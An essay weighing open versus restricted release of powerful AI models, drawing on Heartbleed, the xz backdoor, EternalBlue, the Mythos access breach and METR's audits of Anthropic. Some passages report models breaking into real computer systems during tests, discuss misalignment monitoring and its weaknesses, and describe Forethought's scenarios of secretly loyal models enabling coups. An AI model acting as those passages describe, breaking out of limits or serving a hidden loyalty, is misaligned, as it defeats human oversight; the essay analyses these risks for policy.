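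Defenders also know their own systems. A software maker can read its source code and test a program before release, while an outsider often has to guess how it works. Kapoor and Narayanan cite Google, which found potential flaws more effectively after adding language models to its tools for testing open-source software. They warn that if developers train models to refuse this kind of work, defenders will lose a useful tool while determined attackers train their own models.

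Google's privileged access to its own systems is an advantage in defending them. A rural clinic that bought its software from a supplier usually can't read the source code, and the supplier may not know how the clinic has set up the software. If the software is open source, attackers can read the code too. In biology the advantage mostly disappears, because nobody has privileged access to the human immune system.

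Supporters also claim that diverse systems do not all fail together. In the 2000s, worms, programs that copy themselves between computers, did great damage partly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Kapoor and Narayanan fear something similar if restriction leaves only a few AI companies. Many products would then rely on the same model, and an attacker who found a weakness in it could exploit them all.

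But open release doesn't guarantee variety. If one open model is clearly the best, thousands of developers may build on it and inherit its weaknesses. Variety among AI models also does little to protect hospitals that all run the same patient-record software. The benefit of variety is a good reason to want several independent developers, but a licensing authority could in principle license several.

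The strongest claim on Howard's side is that defenders can stop harm "downstream" of the model, at some point between the model and the victim. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing. Security teams developed them over decades to stop human attackers, but they don't depend on knowing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Screening orders for synthetic DNA has the same advantage.

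Unlike access rules, defences of this kind still work after somebody steals or publishes a model. But they require that somebody can still intervene after an attacker has access to the model, and Bostrom's hypothetical bomb made from glass and a battery would leave almost no chance to do so. They also don't directly support open weights, because an email filter works just as well if the strongest model stays private.

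### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

Howard also relies on the idea that people find and correct errors better in the open. He cites the computer security principle that secrecy alone protects a system poorly, and quotes research groups at Stanford and Princeton, who told the American government that outsiders can find security flaws more easily in open models. Two well-known failures in open-source software suggest that the old programmers' saying "with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" is only partly true.

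OpenSSL is a free software library that encrypts the traffic of a large share of the world's websites. A version that its developers released in March 2012 contained a simple mistake. Two connected computers could exchange short messages to confirm that both were still there, but the program did not check a message's stated length against its actual length. An attacker could send a tiny message, state its length as 64 kilobytes, and receive other contents of the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. Anyone could have read the faulty code, but two years passed before researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the flaw, later named Heartbleed. At the time, OpenSSL had very little money and one full-time developer. After the discovery, large technology companies that had used it for free pledged millions of dollars to support it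 and similar projects.

The xz case was a deliberate attack. XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux, and for years a single volunteer maintained it. From 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the maintainer was too slow and should share control, which he then did. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let the attacker take over a great many servers. Part of the malicious code was disguised as test data. Another part appeared only in the finished package, so anyone reading the project's public code would not have seen it.

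A month later Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning before the backdoor reached most of the stable versions of Linux that businesses use.

Freund had no official responsibility for xz, and a list of approved inspectors probably would not have included him. This is the best evidence for Howard's view that useful defenders can come from anywhere. However, openness also gave the attacker a way in, and the discovery depended on one unusually curious engineer. The public could inspect the code containing Heartbleed for two years, but hardly anybody had the job of doing so.

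An AI model might be able to do that job. A capable model can read every line of a neglected library, and an independent programmer with access to one could check far more code. That would address the weakest part of the old saying, because fewer people would be needed to review the code. The same capability would also help attackers search for flaws.

The analogy with open-source software fails if the flaw is in the AI model itself. When OpenSSL's developers published a repair, website owners installed it because they wanted to keep attackers out. If openness helps researchers discover that a model can design a pathogen, its developer can publish a safer version, but attackers have no reason to replace their dangerous copies. The evidence from open-source software therefore supports giving many people AI tools to inspect other systems more strongly than it supports the belief that a dangerous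 model will become safe because many people have inspected it.

### Stopping harm after a model has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) turned downstream defence into a general programme. It distinguishes measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can get them from "adaptation", which takes the spread of a capability as given and reduces the resulting harm. Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions, which limits warming, and measures such as sea walls, which reduce the harm from a given amount of warming.

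Bernardi and colleagues favour broad defence mainly because the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls over time. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. Rules that apply above a fixed level of ability would therefore eventually reach small companies and perhaps private individuals, which they consider both impractical and undesirable.

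They divide the path to harm into five stages: a developer builds a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it harmfully, that use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation works on the last three stages, through measures they call avoidance, defence and remedy. In their example, a criminal uses a model to write phishing emails tailored to the staff of an arms manufacturer.

| Stage | What happens | How somebody could interrupt it |
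|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that writes persuasive messages | Train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Offer only hosted access and close the accounts of people who break the rules |
| Use | The criminal writes to the manufacturer's staff | Avoidance: make staff names and contact details harder to find, and make punishment a credible threat |
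| Initial harm | An employee falls for a message, and the criminal gets into secret files | Defence: train staff, flag suspicious emails, and let only a few people open the files, with a colleague's approval |
| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon | Remedy: plant false documents among the real ones, and discourage experts from working for that state |

No single measure has to stop every attack. If avoidance, defence and remedy each removed half of the remaining harm, an eighth would be left. That would be a large improvement for phishing, but an eighth of the deaths from an engineered pandemic could still be a catastrophe.

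The table also shows that most of these measures are ordinary. The manufacturer, for example, should probably restrict access to its secret files whether or not AI exists. Bernardi and colleagues offer the framework as a way to come up with other measures, and do not argue that these are the best ones. They want society to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, putting them into practice and measuring the results. They call the capacity to keep this cycle going "resilience".

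The cycle of adaptation may be too slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and that some threats may do irreversible harm even if they go unchecked only briefly. This is probably why they also recommend staged release, in which a company makes a model available gradually so that others have time to prepare. They suggest that defenders could use the most advanced systems to find and fix software flaws faster than attackers with widely available models can exploit them. That plan requires defenders to have better models than everyone else, so it is hard to combine with giving everyone the strongest model on the same day.

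Kapoor and Narayanan are closer to Howard, but they have conditions too. They sort resilience policies by whether they would still be sensible if AI turned out to be much more dangerous than they expect. Most would be, including a free press, technical expertise in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Open model releases and a variety of competing regulators are among the exceptions, because they could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends pursuing these policies "cautiously" and being ready to change course.

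In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan propose specific defences to fund, none of which requires open weights. They want schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses to get AI-assisted "red-teaming", in which friendly experts attack a system to expose its weaknesses. They would extend bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws, beyond technology companies' products. In biology, trusted experts would try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help and report which safeguards failed to stop them.

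Kapoor and Narayanan go further and claim that nonproliferation usually reduces resilience. They argue that it directs attention away from downstream defences and leaves only a few companies' researchers with the deep access that safety research needs. Nonproliferation may distract politicians with limited time, but a licence requirement would not stop a hospital from testing its backups. The point about research access is persuasive, although trusted access for outside researchers would partly answer it. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, treat nonproliferation and resilience as parts of one biosecurity programme. Their plan for the United States covers outbreak detection, tracing attackers, emergency response and industrial supply chains, as well as rules for biological data and AI tools and screening of synthetic DNA orders.

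### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, proposed a more ambitious version of the idea in *My techno-optimism* in November 2023. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but considered AI fundamentally different from other inventions and in need of unusual care. He called his approach "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. "Differential" means that people should speed up defensive technologies more than offensive ones.

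*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Monitoring wastewater and social media has already helped to stop two others. Within a day of scientists publishing the new virus's genetic sequence, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility follow within weeks. Meanwhile, most buildings filter their air, and about 60 per cent of people wear a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The outbreak disappears in two months.

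The scene is optimistic, but the mechanism is sound. An epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If the average would otherwise be three, air filters that halve it bring it to 1.5, and precautions that prevent 40 per cent of the remaining infections bring it to 0.9. This works without anyone finding the attacker, if there was one, and even if four people in ten ignore the advice. Buterin wants defences that work without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

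Air filters are also almost purely defensive, while a general-purpose model may be as useful to a poisoner as to a vaccine designer. Buterin therefore criticises people who promote decentralised AI without paying enough attention to defence. He writes that they may avoid a dictatorship by the group they fear, but that where attack is easier than defence, there will be a constant danger of catastrophe, or of somebody offering protection and then staying in charge permanently.

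He is equally critical of people who would defend society by centralising control, because the centre may be the source of the danger. His examples include the World Health Organization's long failure to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. Slowing all technology would delay its benefits and give an advantage to anyone who cheats.

Critics concerned with AI safety told Buterin that his plan might work if human-level AI were fifty years away, but not if it were three. He found this the most compelling objection and answered it with two kinds of regulation. The first was legal liability, mainly for users but also for companies that build models or offer them as a service. He suggested extending it to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over and uses for a catastrophe, which would give everyone from data centres to laboratories a reason to improve their security. But many of the worst-protected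 owners, such as rural clinics, could not afford the damages or the improvements.

His other answer, in case liability proved too weak, was a "soft pause". Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three major international bodies to keep running. If the bodies withheld their signatures, the world's available computing power would fall by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, giving people time to prepare. The signatures would work for every device or for none, so the bodies could not favour one company or country over another.

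The pause is meant for runaway AI, not ordinary misuse. Still, it would give three institutions a switch for nearly all the world's AI hardware, which is a surprising proposal from an advocate of decentralised defence. He tries to make the switch hard to abuse, but he agrees with supporters of temporary restriction that defenders may need more time than technological progress allows.

### Who pays for the defence

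Even if all these defences would work, somebody has to provide them. Much of the protection they produce is a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they have paid. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same software, and a thorough search for flaws costs $100,000 and saves each hospital $1,000. The total benefit is $1 million, ten times the cost. But a hospital that pays for the whole search itself loses $99,000, while one that waits for another to pay gets the benefit free, so all 1,000 may wait.

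OpenSSL was in roughly this position before Heartbleed. The objection is serious for Howard's argument because access to a tool and a wish to protect people do not by themselves fund tedious work for strangers. Publishing the weights lowers the cost of the search, but there may still be nobody willing to pay for it. Attackers do not have this problem because they keep what they steal.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds the same bad incentives among AI companies. A company gains customers and market share by moving quickly. If it slows down or keeps staff in reserve for an emergency, it bears the whole cost of something that benefits everybody. Companies also avoid committing in advance to specific responses, since vagueness leaves them room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments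 with a game in which players must together contribute enough money to avert a disaster. When players didn't know how much would be enough, contributions collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate.

As a result, according to Mengesha, companies have written detailed policies for preventing harm but very little about what they and others would do if prevention failed. If thieves stole the hospital model, it might be unclear who should warn the hospitals, what the cloud companies should shut down, and whether a regulator would be in charge. The people involved might have to discuss this for the first time during the emergency.

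Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a set of possible emergencies, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for responding to them. In each plan, the organisation would commit to an action and specify its trigger and the resources set aside for it. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to warn hospitals. Organisations with good plans could receive easier treatment from regulators or access to public computing power. An organisation might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

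Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file plans with the registry that they cannot or will not carry out, that it might use the wrong scenarios, and that it could create false confidence. A basic version would be cheap, however, since it needs only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular drills. It would make coordination easier but would not by itself pay for the clinic's new software. Mengesha does not offer it as a replacement for prevention, which remains the better investment against risks to human existence.

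Governments usually supply public goods by funding them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that opportunities for vetoes and excessive procedure have weakened the American state for decades, and that the federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at the tasks resilience requires. Its record on such policies has been underwhelming. Even measures that both sides support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, had led to no concrete federal action when they wrote. As progress on better coordination against computer attacks, they cited a letter from members of Congress.

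They conclude that the United States should get better at ordinary government. This is reasonable advice, but their alternative to restriction then depends on an improvement that they have little evidence to expect soon. A weak state would probably be bad at licensing too, but licensing is easier because an authority might begin with a few large developers, while a resilience programme has to reach thousands of hospitals, schools and local water companies, many of them short of money and staff.

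Private money might fill some of the gap. In the abstract of his talk *The political economy of d/acc* (Dourado, 2024), the economist Eli Dourado argues that private actors have provided many public goods in the past, and that similar methods could reduce AI risks without centralised control. The companies that rescued OpenSSL fit this pattern, but they paid after Heartbleed had made the danger of neglect obvious. Private funding that arrives after a disaster may be good enough for website security, but it is a poor plan for pandemics.

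In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think defences must go beyond restricting access and training models to behave well. They also expect AI to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change, however quickly the models improve. The essay announced a new research organisation that will study, among other things, how to improve resilience.

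Slow adoption of AI is reassuring about jobs but worrying about misuse. Hospitals will be slow to adopt AI for defence for the same reasons that companies are slow to adopt it for everything else. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in their earlier essay that an attacker can cause harm without going through this slow process. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, as long as preserving the status quo does not become the goal. A clinic that needs a year to replace its old software will be exposed for that year unless attackers' models lag behind or someone withholds the strongest ones.

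## Does restriction assume that the controllers manage risk better?

Opponents of licensing raise an objection that would undercut every version of the policy if it were correct. They say that anyone who wants to restrict powerful models to a few institutions must believe that those institutions would manage the risk better than everyone else would. They argue that nobody has shown this, and that companies and governments have abused or lost dangerous things often enough to make it doubtful.

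Whether the charge is fair depends on what "better" means. A supporter of restriction could be claiming any of the following:

- The controllers are better people, and so less likely to want to cause harm.
- They are more competent, and so less likely to lose a model to thieves or overlook an attack.
- There are simply fewer of them, so fewer potential attackers have the model and somebody can keep an eye on those who do.

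Only the claims about character and competence assume that the controllers are better than other people. Hospitals keep morphine in a locked cupboard and give the keys to a few nurses. This doesn't assume that nurses are more honest than visitors, and some nurses do steal drugs. But with only six keys, the pharmacist can count the vials after each shift and question just six people if a vial is missing. This check would work about as well if the hospital had assigned the keys by lottery.

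The claim about numbers still requires controllers who are competent enough to track and secure every copy of the model, though not necessarily more competent than the public. Most proposals also include some vetting, which would be pointless unless it turned away at least a few dangerous people. So supporters usually rely on all these claims to some degree, but their case can rest mostly on the one about numbers.

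### How much the numbers could matter

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten million people use a model that could help with a serious attack. Each year one user in a million attempts one, and 1 per cent of attempts succeed. That makes ten attempts and 0.1 expected successes a year, or about a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one success. Now suppose that only 50,000 licensed staff may use the model, and that they are as malicious and as skilled as everyone else. The expected number of successes falls to 0.0005 a year, or one every 2,000 years, simply because 200 times fewer people have access.

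But insiders may be more dangerous than outsiders. They know the systems, their colleagues trust them, and they may be able to switch off the safeguards. If their attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time, the expected number of successes rises to 0.01 a year. If each success also does ten times the harm, the expected harm is the same as with open access, because the greater harm and a success rate twenty times as high together offset the smaller number of people.

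The two situations are equally harmful only on average. Open access leads to an ordinary attack about every ten years, while licensing leads to one ten times as bad about every hundred years. Someone who mainly fears a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the ordinary attacks.

The example also spreads attackers evenly through the population, although people who want to misuse a model have a reason to apply for jobs that give them access to it. If one of the ten would-be attackers gets hired, the staff include one attacker instead of 0.05. At a 20 per cent success rate, that means 0.2 expected successes a year, twice the figure for open access, so restriction does worse even if an insider's attack is no more harmful than anyone else's. There is some precedent for insider attacks, since the FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

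The sum leaves out two other effects. Attackers without a licence may find a substitute, another route to an equivalent capability. Restriction also removes some defence, because people without access can't use the model to protect anything. The table adds both effects to the example, again with invented figures. Expected harm per year is in units of one ordinary successful attack.

| Assumption | Open access | Licensed access |
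|---|---|---|
| Staff are just like the public | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Insiders succeed 20 per cent of the time and do ten times the harm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Staff are like the public, but half of the outside attackers find a substitute | 0.1 | about 0.05 |
| The same, and with open access the public's defenders cut every attacker's success rate to 0.4 per cent | 0.04 | about 0.05 |
| The same, and under licensing the vetted defenders cut it to 0.7 per cent | 0.04 | about 0.035 |

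If insiders are dangerous enough, licensing loses its entire 200-fold advantage. Even if they are only as dangerous as the public, substitutes reduce the advantage to twofold, and fairly small changes in the quality of the defence then determine which policy is better.

Substitutes and lost defence both became practical problems when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software flaws, so it gave access to about 50 partner organisations to repair important software. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* warns that this "only buys time", because OpenAI, Google and Chinese companies are likely to develop similar abilities. It adds that many schools, hospitals and utilities outside the scheme can't afford good defences or depend on old software that has no fixes.

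The sum also treats each attacker's access as independent, so it leaves out failures that give many attackers access at once. If thieves copied the weights, every outside attacker could have the model. A 5 per cent chance of this each year would add 5 per cent of 0.1, or 0.005, to the expected number of successes, which is ten times the original figure for the licensed staff. The public's defenders would also have had no practice with the model.

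Nobody knows the real figures, so the example can't establish which policy is safer. It does show that a person can favour restriction without thinking well of the controllers. It also shows that the controllers' ability to keep a model from leaking matters a great deal. There is some evidence about that ability.

### The controllers' record

The US National Security Agency (NSA) vets its staff about as thoroughly as any institution. It found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. According to SC Magazine, the agency kept the flaw secret for five years, even though it had suffered other security breaches and some of its staff thought the tool so powerful that they wanted to warn Microsoft. One former employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal", and another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". *The EternalBlue Source Might Have Been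 Able to "Fish DOD with Dynamite"*, a post on the blog emptywheel, points out that keeping the flaw secret left the American military open to the same attack, because it used Windows too.

Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool. According to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*, the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft, Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. In May somebody used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files, demanded payment and copied itself to other machines. It infected more than 300,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Many owners had not installed the fix, which had been available for about two months.

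Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon official, defended the NSA by saying that it had identified a risk and told Microsoft, which acted immediately. A few days after the attack, Fortune (2017) quoted Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, as saying that the United States was "extremely careful" with such flaws, probably more so than any other country. But according to Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017), the agency seems not to have used its official process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw until it could no longer prevent the leak. Bossert's assurance illustrates why the public should not rely on controllers to judge their own performance.

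Still, EternalBlue is a strange case to cite for open access, because the worst known damage came after the tool became publicly available. The obvious remedy would have been for the NSA to tell Microsoft privately in the first year, which is closer to trusted access than to publication. The case is much better evidence against leaving the decision to disclose a flaw to an agency that benefits from keeping it open. The NSA's staff may have been honest and highly skilled, but their job became harder once Microsoft repaired Windows.

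The vetted institutions did not stop the attack on their own either. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that WannaCry tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address, which turned out to stop the program from spreading on most machines. His case, like that of the engineer who found the xz backdoor, counts in favour of broad defence, although he did not need EternalBlue to stop the spread.

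The Mythos breach was quicker and, as far as anyone has reported, harmless. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One of them was a contractor for Anthropic. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the group also used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where the model was. They used it regularly for two weeks before Bloomberg published the story. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic said it was investigating and, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained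 access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, found no evidence that the breach had affected its core systems.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak was "bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A scheme with 50 licence holders can likewise give access to many more than 50 people, because it includes every employee and contractor whom the holders let in. Lindner also inferred that China must already have broken in, but this is a guess.

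Once EternalBlue leaked, anyone could copy the code and nobody could get it back. But the forum users had only hosted access to Mythos, so Anthropic could shut them out once it knew about them. A controller who makes mistakes may therefore still be able to limit the damage, as long as the weights stay on its servers. The breach shows that Anthropic's access controls were weak, but it doesn't show that thieves could have taken the weights.

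Sometimes a controller has a clean record because its models are not yet very capable. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by acting against people's wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this judgment for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with it as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought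 its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

This review covered loss of control, not misuse, so it doesn't directly address criminals. But it weakens the common inference that a company has managed its models well if they have not yet caused a disaster. The models may instead have been unable to do much damage. If that is the main reason there has been no disaster, the company's past safety is weak evidence of how it will cope with more capable models.

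Evidence on misuse itself is mixed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter that detects dangerous requests) that the company had not noticed earlier. The gap concerned known types of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of that risk, but not above "low". In August the company also admitted, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), to "a failure of operational security" after models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

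In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier claim by Anthropic that there was very little risk of its models automating research and development in a way that led to catastrophe. METR agreed with the conclusion, relying partly on its own tests, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For example, when summarising a staff survey, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Mistakes like this are ordinary, and many organisations would not have invited an outsider to find them. But they make it hard to defend restriction on the grounds that the controllers are exceptionally competent.

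However, the charge depends on a comparison with the public. There is no good record of the public managing the same risk, because nobody has released a model like Mythos to everyone on the first day.

### The argument from power

Howard worries more about what the controllers might do deliberately with a technology that nobody else can match than about a leak, which they would at least want to prevent.

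Howard traces the case for restriction to an old distrust of ordinary people. He writes that the opponents of the Enlightenment relied on an assumption he finds in the philosopher Joseph de Maistre: "Man in general, if reduced to himself, is too wicked to be free." Howard thinks the results of giving people education and the vote have proved this wrong. He sees the same assumption in "elite panic", the tendency of those in authority to expect the public to behave badly in a disaster and therefore to try to control people. His example is the writer Rebecca Solnit's account of the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, which she says turned the public against one-party rule and led to a rebirth of civil society.

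This is a fair warning about how officials think in an emergency, but as an objection to licensing it only works against people who think badly of the public in general. Someone can admire how the citizens of Mexico City behaved after an earthquake and still not want all of them to own a machine that designs pathogens, because misuse depends on rare exceptions. In the example above, 999,999 users out of every million never attempt an attack, and the chance of a successful attack each year is still nearly one in ten.

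De Maistre's premise that people are generally too wicked to be free is also a bad argument for giving control to any elite. If the premise is true, it applies to the people who run AI companies too, and they would have much more power to do harm.

Howard is more convincing about how control affects the controllers. A company whose secret model handled most of what people read and write could shape their beliefs and censor whatever it liked. A licensing board with the final say over who may build such models might become the most powerful group in the world. Howard also expects well-intentioned organisations to end up controlled by people who are expert at pursuing profit. Even if today's controllers are unusually decent, their decency is a poor basis for a permanent system because other people will eventually replace them.

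He had made a related argument about six weeks earlier with the philosopher Seth Lazar and Arvind Narayanan, in response to a statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Leaders of the AI industry were among the signatories. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that the greatest risks from technology have come from the people who control it and use it to accumulate power and wealth. It said that the signatories were in the best position to do this, and that the regulations they wanted would strengthen that position. It also warned against people who want both to profit from "bringing the people fire" and to "be trusted as the firefighters".

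The argument made by Lazar and colleagues shows that the industry's own word is not enough to justify a rule that benefits the industry. But a conflict of interest does not make a warning false. Lazar and colleagues themselves expect a "rogue human" with AI's help to be a danger much sooner than a rogue AI, and the same worry leads others to favour vetting users.

At least one controller has recently used its position in its own interest. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay of July 2026, describes an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen a model's answers when users appeared to be training a competing system. The company reversed the policy after researchers objected. The author accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he considers many leaders of AI companies thoughtful and serious. But he argues that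 "good intentions are not a governance system", and he is bothered most by the company's assumption that it was entitled to make the decision.

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, partly agrees. In a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he called "strong antibodies against corporate power" healthy in a free society. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filters on biology questions and the delay of Mythos. These points count in Anthropic's favour as evidence about character, but Howard's argument does not depend on the controllers being bad people today.

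Forethought, a research organisation, took the worry about power furthest in its 2025 work on AI-enabled coups. Anyone seizing a state has traditionally needed many people, such as soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and these people can refuse. If AI systems did the work instead, a leader would need far fewer willing helpers. Forethought describes several ways this might happen. An institution's AI workforce might obey its leader rather than the law. Somebody might secretly train a model to serve them, and it could then spread through the government or the army before anyone noticed. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI with unmatched abilities in areas such as hacking or military planning.

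Mythos made part of this risk easier to imagine in 2026. A small group with a model that finds and exploits software flaws on its own might disable communications or autonomous military systems at a critical moment. Restricting the model to vetted partners hinders outside plotters by denying them access, but it also gives them a strong reason to infiltrate or pressure the company. It also leaves the company with an advantage over everyone who has no access.

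The possibility of a coup also means that the smallest possible group of licensed staff is not the safest one. Cutting the group from 50,000 to 500 would reduce the expected number of attacks by rogue employees by another factor of a hundred, but it would also leave fewer people who could expose a leader's attempt to seize power or refuse to help with it. Forethought wants developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies and to test models for hidden loyalties. Access would still be restricted, but power would be much more divided than if a single company or agency controlled access.

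### Holding a few actors to account

Supporters of restriction can accept much of this and reply that a few powerful actors are easier to constrain than millions of ordinary ones.

The controllers could divide authority, for example, as banks often do by requiring two people to approve a large payment. Suppose, as before, that one person in a million would attempt an attack, and that the dangerous version of a model answers only when two people approve the request. If the two are independent, the chance that both are attackers is one in a trillion. Such a rule can't be enforced on someone who has the weights at home. But colleagues are not fully independent. A manager may choose the second person, or a whole team may come to share the same convictions. And people at the top who were planning a coup could probably change the rule.

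Liability also works better on a company than on an anonymous user, because a company has an address, assets and investors who want to protect those assets. It works less well on leaders who expect to control the courts.

The most developed reply is that outsiders can audit the controllers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and to non-public information. A small non-profit could therefore examine four leading developers in a single exercise, which it could never do for ten million people with copies of the weights.

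An audit's value depends on its terms, which varied even within one autumn. For the misalignment review of 20 October, METR had only the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part, though it removed nothing. By then Anthropic had announced better terms for later work. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported on a Japanese news site that six METR employees would get nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic would be unable to veto publication of their risk analysis.

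The results of METR's wider access appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. In a companion document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explained that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers.

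That may be a good reason, since published research secrets could help others build dangerous models sooner. But it means readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only to the extent that METR is independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks it is not. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a company would probably have to decline to audit it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank has no power to remove its supervisors.

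Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, as an accountant can check whether a company has the money it claims to have. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She thinks outside checks are valuable, but fears that people are talking about audits before there is anything definite to audit. Her concern is loss of control, and an auditor looking at misuse has somewhat easier questions to ask, such as who had access last month, whether the filters were running, and how long the company took to notice an unauthorised user. An auditor who asked these questions regularly might have caught the eleven-month gap much earlier.

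Voluntary promises are also weak because the company can rewrite them. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, Calvin complained that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. He may be right, but supporters of restriction need limits that the controller cannot lift when they become inconvenient. Their reply is therefore a good argument for audits with legal force, but a much weaker defence of the current arrangements.

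Supporters of restriction can also reply that Howard, in betting on well-meaning users, assumes that the public is competent. He has not proved this any more than the companies have proved their own competence. Someone who publishes the weights of a dangerous model also decides for everybody else, including people who would rather nobody had it.

Howard could answer that the two presumptions are not equal, because people should be free to use a tool until somebody gives a good reason to stop them. This argument seems right for phishing, where each mistake does limited harm. It is less persuasive for a model that could help start a pandemic, because the people who would die never agreed to the risk.

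### What each side would have to show

Examples of careless or greedy controllers are enough to rebut anyone who asks the public to trust an AI company because its staff are good people or exceptionally careful, but not the argument that restriction reduces risk by limiting how many people have access. To rebut that argument, opponents of restriction would have to show that the average insider is so much more dangerous than the average outsider (200 times, with the invented figures) that having fewer insiders does not help. Alternatively, they could show that attackers would soon get an equivalent model anyway, that the excluded defenders would have prevented more harm than the restriction does, or that no realistic law could make the controllers submit to inspection.

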